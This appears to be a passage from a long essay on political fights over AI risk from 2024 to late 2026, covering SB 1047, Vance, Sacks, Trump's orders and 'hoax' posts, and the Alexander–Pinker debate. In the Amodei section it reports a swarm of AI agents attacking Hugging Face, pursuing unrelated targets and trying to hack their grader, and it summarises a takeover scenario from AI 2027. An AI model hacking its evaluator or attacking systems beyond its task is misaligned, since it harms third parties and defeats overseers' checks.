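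The companies used more careful language in their formal letters. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) quotes Meta and Google warning that the bill would drive AI development out of California. Andreessen Horowitz's co-founder had called preventable deaths from slower AI a form of murder, but the firm told Wiener it was confident that he meant to protect Californians, which it called "a laudable goal" (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024).

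Companies did not divide by camp either. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Yet the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. Anthropic withheld its support at first because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the rules were premature, but it changed its position after Wiener amended them.

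More than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed the bill. Dean Ball, a policy writer and critic of the bill, complained that some of them dismissed the possibility of an AI catastrophe and simply disliked AI. He thought the AI safety movement was broadly "techno-optimist" and hoped it would compromise with people like him instead of joining a general campaign against AI.

The bill passed the state Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post drawn from anonymous supporters, also reports that Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll that both sides worded together.

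Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that large models would face strict standards even when they did harmless work. He wanted rules that considered where people used a system and whether it made critical decisions.

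Astral Codex Ten questions whether anyone really opposed the bill for being too lenient on small models, and points out that terrorists who adapted a powerful model would be unlikely to obey rules about its use. It suggests that donors influenced Newsom. The investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall campaign, apparently lobbied against the bill. The donor explanation is a plausible guess by people who had just lost.

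The labels had little visible effect on the result. Legislators passed the bill by wide margins despite them, and Newsom did not use them. He wrote that he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with anyone who saw no problem to solve. Wiener also avoided the language of doom. In his office's response, he called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in oversight of "massive corporations", which could appeal to people however likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower bill of Wiener's, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

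### Vance in Paris and Kyle in Munich

On 11 February 2025, US Vice President J. D. Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" and asked America's European friends to look at AI with optimism (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025).

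Vance also made practical arguments. He said small companies were paying heavy legal costs to comply with Europe's privacy law, and some had blocked European users to avoid them. AI would need power plants and chip factories, he said, and some European countries were making these harder to build. He added that when a huge company asks for safety regulations, politicians should find out whether the rules would help the public or the company. Andreessen had made the same point about the companies he called bootleggers. The suspicion is reasonable, but three of the largest AI companies had just spent months opposing safety rules in California.

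Vance did not call anybody a doomer, and he conceded that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", as Hodges (2025) records in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. But his term "hand-wringing" made caution sound like a nervous habit. It portrayed people who wanted companies to test their models more thoroughly as timid, without giving a reason why more testing would be a mistake. The United States did not join the more than 60 countries that signed the summit's statement (Associated Press, 2025), and neither did Britain.

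Three days later Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that "we reject the doomsayers and the pessimists". He then announced that the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would become the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) noted how similar his language was to Vance's.

Kyle was an optimist by temperament and in much of his policy, but in the rest of *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* he accepted the central fear in the doomers' forecast. He said that losing control of advanced AI, particularly AGI, "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and said that people had found ways around the safeguards of every model the institute had tested.

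The institute therefore kept studying how AI could escape human control, and gained a new team to study criminal misuse. Kyle said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change", but the same announcement said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports objections from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

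The minister denounced doomsayers but kept the research they wanted, and ruled out a subject that mattered most to AI ethics researchers, who were rarely called doomers. It is less clear how much the institute gave up. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, the new name mainly changed how the work sounded.

### The ban on state AI laws

Republicans in Congress next tried to stop states from enforcing laws like SB 1047. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state regulation of AI for ten years. Supporters said companies, especially small ones, could not follow 50 different sets of rules. Opponents answered that Congress had passed no national rules to replace the states' rules, so the ban would leave people unprotected for a decade.

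Those opponents included 40 state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors, and few of them resembled the researchers at MIRI. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted states to be able to protect children online and protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. On 1 July, after her compromise with Senator Ted Cruz collapsed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from its version of the bill.

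The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz, the ban's leading supporter, also voted to remove it once he knew it would fail. The alliance that defeated the ban included a governor defending his state's powers and a senator defending country singers. Neither was a pessimist about AI in any useful sense, and calling them doomers would not have answered their objections.

The Trump administration kept trying to curb state AI laws in other ways. In December 2025 the president signed an order intended to weaken them, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress to limit them.

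### David Sacks's three complaints

By then the most prominent critic of doomers in government was David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump had appointed special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Over six months, he moved from criticizing doomers' predictions to criticizing their funding, and then to warning that their pessimism would harm the country.

In August 2025 Sacks posted that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) sets out his reasons. Sacks said doomers had expected one AI to improve itself suddenly and leave every rival behind, but the leading models performed about equally well and kept overtaking each other. He added that open-source models offered 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost, which spread power more widely, and that start-ups were building specialised tools on top of general models. He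 also said people still had to give the models context, prompt them heavily and check their work. He called predictions of mass unemployment "as overhyped as AGI itself".

Sacks argued from evidence, and some of it was good. Close competition is evidence against the idea that a single AI would race ahead of all others, but it is much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's fear that a careless company would go ahead if a careful one held back. Cheap open models also give power to people who want to misuse it. Models needed supervision in the summer of 2025, but that could not show that later models would need it too. Sacks was declaring a forecast wrong before the period it covered had ended. His confidence came largely from doubting that AGI was near, so he fits Yglesias's description of optimists as people who don't believe in superintelligence.

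In November Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex", funded by rich effective altruists, had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. As evidence, he cited a survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Sacks told the head of the software company Salesforce that a "fit of pessimism" could cost America its lead over China. Bove (2026) reports in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* that Sacks called this a "self-inflicted injury". His examples were 1,200 different state AI laws and Senator Bernie Sanders's call to halt data centre construction.

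Sacks was using "pessimism" for almost any reason to restrict the industry. But someone can dislike a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills and still expect wonderful things from AI. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, had also asked for more limits on data centres. Sacks had reason to worry that differing state laws could slow American companies down. Some restrictions might still help the United States in the race with China if China were ahead on safety as well as speed, or if American companies lost customers because people did not trust them.

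### Who paid for what

Sacks took his funding claim from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how people talk about technology and has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI. Roytburg (2025) explains in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a few donors: the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. She put the total at more than $1 billion, most of it from Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy.

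These donors gave a great deal of money to work on AI risk, and some of it paid for political campaigning. The Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored SB 1047, received money from Open Philanthropy, and it is fair for voters to know that. But Weiss-Blatt's total covers efforts to "study or mitigate" the risk, which include university laboratories and technical research, some of it at OpenAI and Anthropic, and such research is not a publicity campaign. The donors also don't fit neatly into two camps, because one of them, Buterin, wrote one of the best-known defences of techno-optimism.

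The survey gives even less support to the idea that this money created the public's distrust. Sacks would need evidence that Americans became more distrustful after hearing from the funded groups, or that they repeated those groups' particular fears. The student and blogger Matthew Adelstein replied to Sacks that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, "rather than existential risk". Sacks also said at Davos that optimism was low across Western countries, including those where these groups presumably had less influence than in America. China differs from the United States in many ways besides its lack of effective altruists, including its recent economic growth and government control of the news.

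In August 2025 a political fund called Leading the Future began with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light national regulation of AI. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; Ron Conway, an investor from Newsom's circle; and Joe Lonsdale, who had praised e/acc as a cultural counterforce to doomers. Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up a rival network called Public First to support candidates who wanted stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to one of Public First's groups.

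| Money | Approximate amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Donors on Weiss-Blatt's list | More than $1 billion over many years | Research, organisations and advocacy on existential risk |
| Leading the Future | More than $100 million at its launch | Elections |
| Anthropic's gift to Public First's network | $20 million | Elections and campaigning on AI policy |

The $1 billion is ten times Leading the Future's first budget, but much of it went on research, so the comparison is misleading. Vance told an audience in Paris that companies would invest about $700 billion in AI in 2028, more than half of it in the United States. The American share alone comes to nearly $1 billion a day. Most of the investment would go on buildings and chips rather than persuasion, but an industry that large can easily afford more lobbyists than its critics can.

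Leading the Future's first major target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. The fund's advertisements to Manhattan voters attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company co-founded by Lonsdale that does business with America's immigration enforcement agency. Calling Bores a doomer might have pleased the fund's supporters in Silicon Valley, but its strategists apparently did not think the word would change many votes. If voters decided the election on immigration, the result would be weak evidence of their views on AI.

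We can't judge people's sincerity from their finances, either, without some idea of what they would have believed unpaid. Hendrycks gave away about $20 million of shares in an AI company after critics called them a conflict of interest, which few people would do for a cause they thought was fake. Sacks's interests were larger and more complicated. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government and is very hostile to him, says he sold $200 million of holdings related to cryptocurrency but kept many technology investments under an ethics waiver. His firm had also taken steps to sell its stakes in Meta and Musk's company xAI. Sacks could still be right that open models are good for start-ups, and Hendrycks could be sincere but wrong about extinction.

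### The White House changes course

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but declined to release it to the public, judging it too dangerous. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) traces the administration's next steps to that announcement. Officials became especially concerned about the newest models' cybersecurity capabilities.

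White House staff drafted an order inviting companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The comparison was misleading, because companies need the FDA's approval to sell a new medicine, while the planned system was voluntary and the draft ruled out any compulsory licence.

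Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand, when some technology executives were already travelling to Washington, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Sacks, who had left his advisory post in March but now co-chaired the president's council on science and technology, had telephoned him to object, as had Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) quotes Trump as saying, "I didn't like certain aspects of it." He also said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

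The labels figured in the dispute over President Trump's AI executive order. Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the discussions who said the order was unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted". Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that callers who opposed the order succeeded by appealing to "the accelerationist crowd" among the president's economic officials and the vice president's staff. Rejecting a policy because of who wants it is what one would expect if the camps had become identities.

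But the camp labels explain less than they seem to. The same person told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation", and he would have hated it whoever proposed it. OpenAI supported the order after opposing SB 1047. Musk had backed SB 1047, which was much stricter, but opposed the order even though it was voluntary. OpenAI and Musk's company both had commercial reasons to care about the details, and neither's change of position fits a switch between "doomer" and "accelerationist" camps.

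Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, 12 days after abandoning the first. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* reported that the government's early-access period had fallen from 90 days to 30. Participation was still voluntary, and the order still ruled out compulsory licensing. The government would use its early access to look for weaknesses in federal computer systems and critical infrastructure. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, described the order as a sharp reversal, and it was one for an administration whose vice president had dismissed hand-wringing about safety 16 months earlier.

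The objectors probably won the 60 days. Outsiders can't tell whether they did so by calling the policy a doomer idea or by persuading Trump that a three-month wait would help China. They did not stop the government from looking at advanced models before release, because a model that could break into important systems was a problem for officials of any temperament. The policy had changed more in response to two months of events than it had during two years of arguments about extinction.

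The administration avoided saying that it had changed its mind. It named the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* and opened it with a promise not to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) note in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* that the White House denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models. Kyle had done much the same in Munich, where he attacked pessimists and replaced "safety" with "security" while his scientists continued to study the loss of human control. In both countries, the labels influenced what politicians called a policy more than whether they adopted it.

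The June order's narrow purpose also limits what it shows about the wider dispute. Someone could support the order while thinking that p(doom) is zero. The administration later completed the framework for sharing new models without endorsing any of the pessimists' larger fears, which Trump called a "hoax" in September.

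## Warnings from AI companies and the president's reply, September to December 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies must slow AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him that weekend. On Monday, President Trump called the danger a hoax. Earlier attacks by politicians on AI pessimists had usually targeted researchers, campaigners and donors, but Trump was answering the heads of two companies that build AI.

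### Amodei's case for slowing down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) starts with AI's potential benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease only a few years before doctors could cure it. He therefore accepts Andreessen's premise that delay can lead to deaths, but he thinks speed has become more dangerous.

Amodei writes that AI had been improving much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He fears that researchers will lose the ability to understand and control the results. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked the company Hugging Face in July. By his account, the agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group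 and tried to hack the grader scoring them. Nobody was hurt, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026), published by Axios, introduced the news with the early end of that range, "as soon as six months from now".

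Under Amodei's plan, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so that they could check whether it kept its promises. Some bank supervisors already work this way. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would help them, because competition law may forbid some agreements. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its competitors did, but the rest of the plan depends on others. Amodei adds that "pacing" doesn't mean halting, and that progress would still seem fast.

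He also thinks the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 "made little sense", because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not deceive people or carry out attacks to any serious extent, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, and Amodei believes that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the earlier inequality for a pause, (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*, he is claiming that *p* − *q* used to be close to zero and is now large. Someone could accept this claim without becoming more pessimistic about *p*.

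People who signed the 2023 letter can reasonably reply that governments need years to train inspectors, write treaties and set up regulators, and that none of this requires a powerful model. If governments had started in 2023, some of the agreements Amodei wants might already exist.

The larger difficulty is China. In an essay that January, Amodei argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. He now thinks a coordinated slowdown could preserve America's lead. That is possible if the lead is longer than the delay or if China slows down too, but a lead of a few months wouldn't survive a delay of a year or two.

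### The "hoax" posts and the call to Huang

On Monday 14 September Trump posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a "HOAX". He said that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press report, presents these posts alongside Altman's from the previous weekend, in which he wrote that no amount of competitive pressure on America "should justify recklessness".

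Trump questioned the business sense of the AI companies' leaders, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. His question undermines the usual accelerationist explanation for such calls. Since 2023, Andreessen and others had said that big AI companies want rules because rules would crush their smaller rivals. If the rules would ruin the big companies, that explanation fails, and it becomes more likely that their leaders are simply frightened.

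Trump also claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. That is hard to reconcile with his calling "all other things bad" a hoax, along with the idea of a takeover. If he had dismissed only a takeover, he could consistently have thought that a model was dangerous in the wrong hands.

The president's allies had been saying for days that someone was manufacturing the alarm. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) reports that as warnings spread across social media the week before, David Sacks and his co-hosts on the podcast All-In suggested a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation). They linked it to the election season and competition from open-source AI.

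That Monday, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed on stage at the All-In podcast's summit in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump assured an audience of thousands that "the robots will not be taking over". Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, wrote that both men were rejecting doomerism more and more clearly. But Huang was less scornful than Trump. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*, notes that Huang agreed with Trump and then praised an Anthropic whistleblower at the same event. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), Huang acknowledged the whistleblower's courage but thought the panic gave people a false choice.

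Trump said little about AI itself that was new. Vance had already dismissed safety concerns in Paris, and Sacks had blamed pessimism for endangering America's lead over China. But Trump made the issue one of political loyalty, accusing Democrats of stoking the panic and listing fear of AI as a hoax alongside climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. Basu thinks Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own, and the call for safety as an attempt to deny him his place in history.

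After Trump posted his list, a Republican who worried about AI was disagreeing with the president about who his enemies were, as well as with Sacks or Vance about a technology. Leavers and Remainers became groups only through a long referendum campaign, but America's parties already existed, and their supporters had disliked each other for decades. A voter who had never thought about superintelligence could work out from the list which opinion belonged to which party. The list could not by itself make Republicans agree with Trump, and some of the party's best-known politicians had already asked for tighter rules on AI.

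The accusation also fitted its new targets, Amodei and Altman, badly. Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" consisted mostly of non-profits and their donors, who had no product to sell, whereas Amodei and Altman earned their living from AI. Share prices slipped on Monday morning on the prospect of slower building.

### Whether the warnings were a corporate plot

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to the conspiracy theories a month later in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He distinguishes several versions, in which companies might be advertising how powerful their products are, distracting people from present harms such as plagiarism, or seeking rules that only a few large firms could satisfy.

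He answers that experts who don't work for the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. He adds that the heads of the companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the warnings would be "incredibly dumb" as plots to make money.

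The point about timing is the most convincing, because someone who warned about superintelligence before founding an AI company can't have invented the warning to raise its share price. But a sincere person may still favour rules that happen to suit their business, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a reason to read each proposed rule closely, as it was with SB 1047.

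Critics of the industry also alleged a conspiracy. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the "psyop" story through long Twitter threads and tabloid articles that looked planted. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups were also spreading the opposite message. Funding can explain why people heard so much from both sides that month, but it isn't evidence about whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

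### Huang's forecast of zero

On his podcast on 23 September, the journalist Ezra Klein asked Huang about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had put the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10–20%. Huang said the figure was "not grounded on science" and that such predictions were "hurtful" because, for example, they might scare young people out of going to college. He called the doomers' track record "literally horrible". Scribner (2026) points out in *Enough predictions* that Hinton himself had described estimates like his as a "wild guess".

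Huang was right that nobody has measured this probability. But his own prediction, a 0% risk of AI ending the world by 2030, has no measurement behind it either, so it is no more scientific than Hinton's. His figure should be lower than Hinton's because it covers a shorter period and a worse outcome.

Taken literally, 0% is also a much stronger claim than 10%. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

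P(catastrophe | evidence) = P(evidence | catastrophe) × P(catastrophe) / P(evidence).

If someone starts by giving catastrophe a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. Someone who really meant 0% would be no more worried after watching agents take over the internet. Huang more likely meant that the risk was too small to worry about.

Only weeks earlier, Huang had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks are compatible if he expects any laboratory in trouble to slow down in time. His low forecast would then depend on people noticing and admitting danger, and he was discouraging some of the people who might do so.

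### Who belonged in which camp

eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the dispute by the news agency AFP, appeared the morning after Trump's posts. It describes "warring camps" with a cautious middle between them. Amodei is the guide's best example of a doomer inside the industry, alongside Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The accelerationists include Andreessen, Sacks, Garry Tan, Huang and Yann LeCun. Altman's OpenAI is in the middle with Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

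A reader who knew nothing about the dispute would have learned a good deal from this. AFP had added a third group to the doomers and boomers of 2023, and it mentioned the charge that Amodei was a hypocrite for building what he feared. Several people fit their places poorly, however:

| Person | AFP's camp | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Doomers | Expects AI to cure most major diseases and wants companies to keep building it |
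| Altman | Cautious middle | Had agreed with Amodei that weekend about slowing down |
| Huang | Accelerationists | Had praised the courage of Anthropic's whistleblower the day before |
| LeCun | Accelerationists | Is best known for doubting the danger, which is a forecast and not a view about speed |

The guide put Amodei beside Yudkowsky and put Altman in another group, although Amodei and Altman had just asked for the same thing. Amodei would have objected to being grouped with Yudkowsky. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) reports that he criticised "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024, when he published his long essay on AI's risks in January. He is a doomer if the word means someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe, but clearly not if it means someone who expects efforts to prevent one to fail.

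AFP's guide does not place Elon Musk in any of its present-day camps. It mentions him in its account of the doomers, as an early investor in OpenAI who feared Google and as a signer of the pause letter. By September 2026 he ran an AI company, had lobbied Trump against a voluntary safety order in May, and was again asking for more oversight. The guide also attributes the 2023 attempt to remove Altman to "safety-focused colleagues". That is accurate for some of them, but it omits the complaint about honesty that they had described under oath four months before the guide appeared.

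### Alexander against Pinker

On 20 September, Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker had doubted predictions of AI doom since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and Alexander had lost patience with his social media posts. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, writing that staged debates reward put-downs and "reduce a complex issue to a dichotomy". Alexander answered in writing on 6 October, and Pinker replied at much greater length on 23 November.

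Pinker and Alexander disagree first about what intelligence is. Pinker argues that doomers treat it as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still. Progress may level off eventually, but he sees no good reason to expect it to stop just below human ability.

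Alexander also reviews Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 the two discussed why GPT-3 failed at questions such as how many trophies are on a table that held two before someone added another. Alexander expected larger models to answer such questions correctly, but Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 got them right, and an OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially.

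Alexander has won the argument over whether AI would keep improving. His argument that intelligence is one thing is less convincing. He points out that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, that researchers have found the same pattern in rats and primates, and that AI models that translate better also write sonnets and forecast politics better. But he compares models of different generations, and each generation had more of almost everything. New cars have better brakes and better radios than old ones, but that doesn't mean a single quality improves both.

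Alexander doesn't really need the point, because a system could be poor at many things and still be dangerous if it were far better than people at hacking, persuasion and biology. Pinker's stronger objection is that experiments take time, since even a brilliant scientist has to wait for cells to grow. Each increase in intelligence may also add less power than the last. Richard Hanania's article on such diminishing returns led to the emails published in his *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. If either objection is right, a superintelligent system would be less overwhelming than Alexander fears, though the growing risk of cyberattacks doesn't depend on laboratory experiments.

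Pinker has also criticized the doomers' argument as a chain of abstract reasoning that adds "one dubious assumption after another", in remarks reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). If a catastrophe requires ten steps, each 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, its probability is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. That is a good reason to distrust a long story told with confidence, but it only limits the probability of one route to catastrophe. Five independent routes of 11% each would make some catastrophe about 43% likely, although real routes would overlap and the true figure would be lower. Even 11% is not reassuring, and it is close to the forecasts that Huang called unscientific.

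The longest of the three letters, Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with a scenario from *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander helped write in April 2025. In it, an AI spreads factories and solar panels around the humans until they are in its way, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, and that the forecasters' most likely year, 2027, was then about six weeks away.

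This last point is a little unfair. The forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but their median dates were later, as Pinker acknowledges, and the scenario he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance, and 2029 and 2030 10% each has 2027 as the most likely year and 2030 as the median, but still thinks human-level AI probably won't arrive in 2027.

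Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire that awards Pinker the victory, describes two further disagreements. Pinker dismisses probabilities like Alexander's as "moods with decimal points". He also regards AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard, since a machine that killed everyone would soon lose its power supply. The scenario in *AI 2027* was written to meet that objection, because its AI waits until it has its own factories. Alexander expects people to hand over that much control, and Pinker doesn't. This is a central disagreement, and people can track it by watching how much industry they allow AI to run.

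Alexander mostly kept the quarrel about character separate from Pinker's arguments by promising to answer the arguments before "directly impugning your honor". He had accused Pinker of making, or helping to spread, the claim that people fear AI because they are male and can't be trusted because of their "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker replied that he had never called Alexander names, admired Alexander's integrity, and had called only the scenarios preposterous. He added that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

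Pinker has not always separated criticism of people's reasoning from criticism of the groups they belong to. In his 2023 remarks, he wrote that people worried about AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The habit is a fair target because readers can check the reasoning for it, but membership is not evidence of whether the reasoning is sound. Alexander also made remarks that give readers no information about AI, writing that Pinker's public writing on the subject was "dishonorable" and that he would enjoy watching Pinker squirm on stage.

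Criticising people's past predictions is different from criticising their lifestyles or honour. Alexander's list of Pinker's mistakes and Huang's claim that doomers have a horrible record are personal but relevant, because people who have often been wrong about a subject deserve less trust on it. A fair critic would also count the successes and apply the same test to both camps.

Robbins says both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. This slightly exaggerates their agreement, since by Robbins's own account Alexander would want a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research failed. Still, they are much closer on policy than the labels "frightened man" and "calm man" suggest, and the bitterness seems to come from how each thinks the other has treated his friends.

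### Agreements across the camps

On 18 November, five days before Pinker's last letter appeared, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Pinker signed it, as did many of the people he was criticising. The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists and included Pinker, Tegmark and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86* (November 2026).

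The signers need not have agreed about AI, because a shared dislike of one company can unite people about as easily as a shared belief can. A safety researcher could sign because Anthropic was moving too fast, and an accelerationist because it lectured its competitors while doing the same as them. The signatures would be hard to explain if doomers and accelerationists were simply two teams, since AFP had named Anthropic's head as the doomers' leading figure in the industry. As with the pause letter of 2023, the signatures are little evidence of the signers' forecasts.

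Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had answered Andreessen's essay in 2023, shortened his AI forecast without changing sides in the debate. He announced on 13 November that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (November 2026) gives AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason for the change.

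Patel's announcement was about when superintelligence would arrive, and whether an earlier date is good news depends on what one expects superintelligence to do. The announcement does weaken the position of people who, like Sacks in 2025, are optimistic mainly because they think superintelligence is far off. They will need another reason for optimism if Patel persuades them that it is near.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Brockman was also one of the main backers of Leading the Future,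 the fund that campaigns for light regulation. He could consistently prefer an agreement among companies to a law, but few people who saw the fund's advertisements would have guessed that one of its donors thought superintelligence might not be worth building.

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually came next, its perplexity is

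(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

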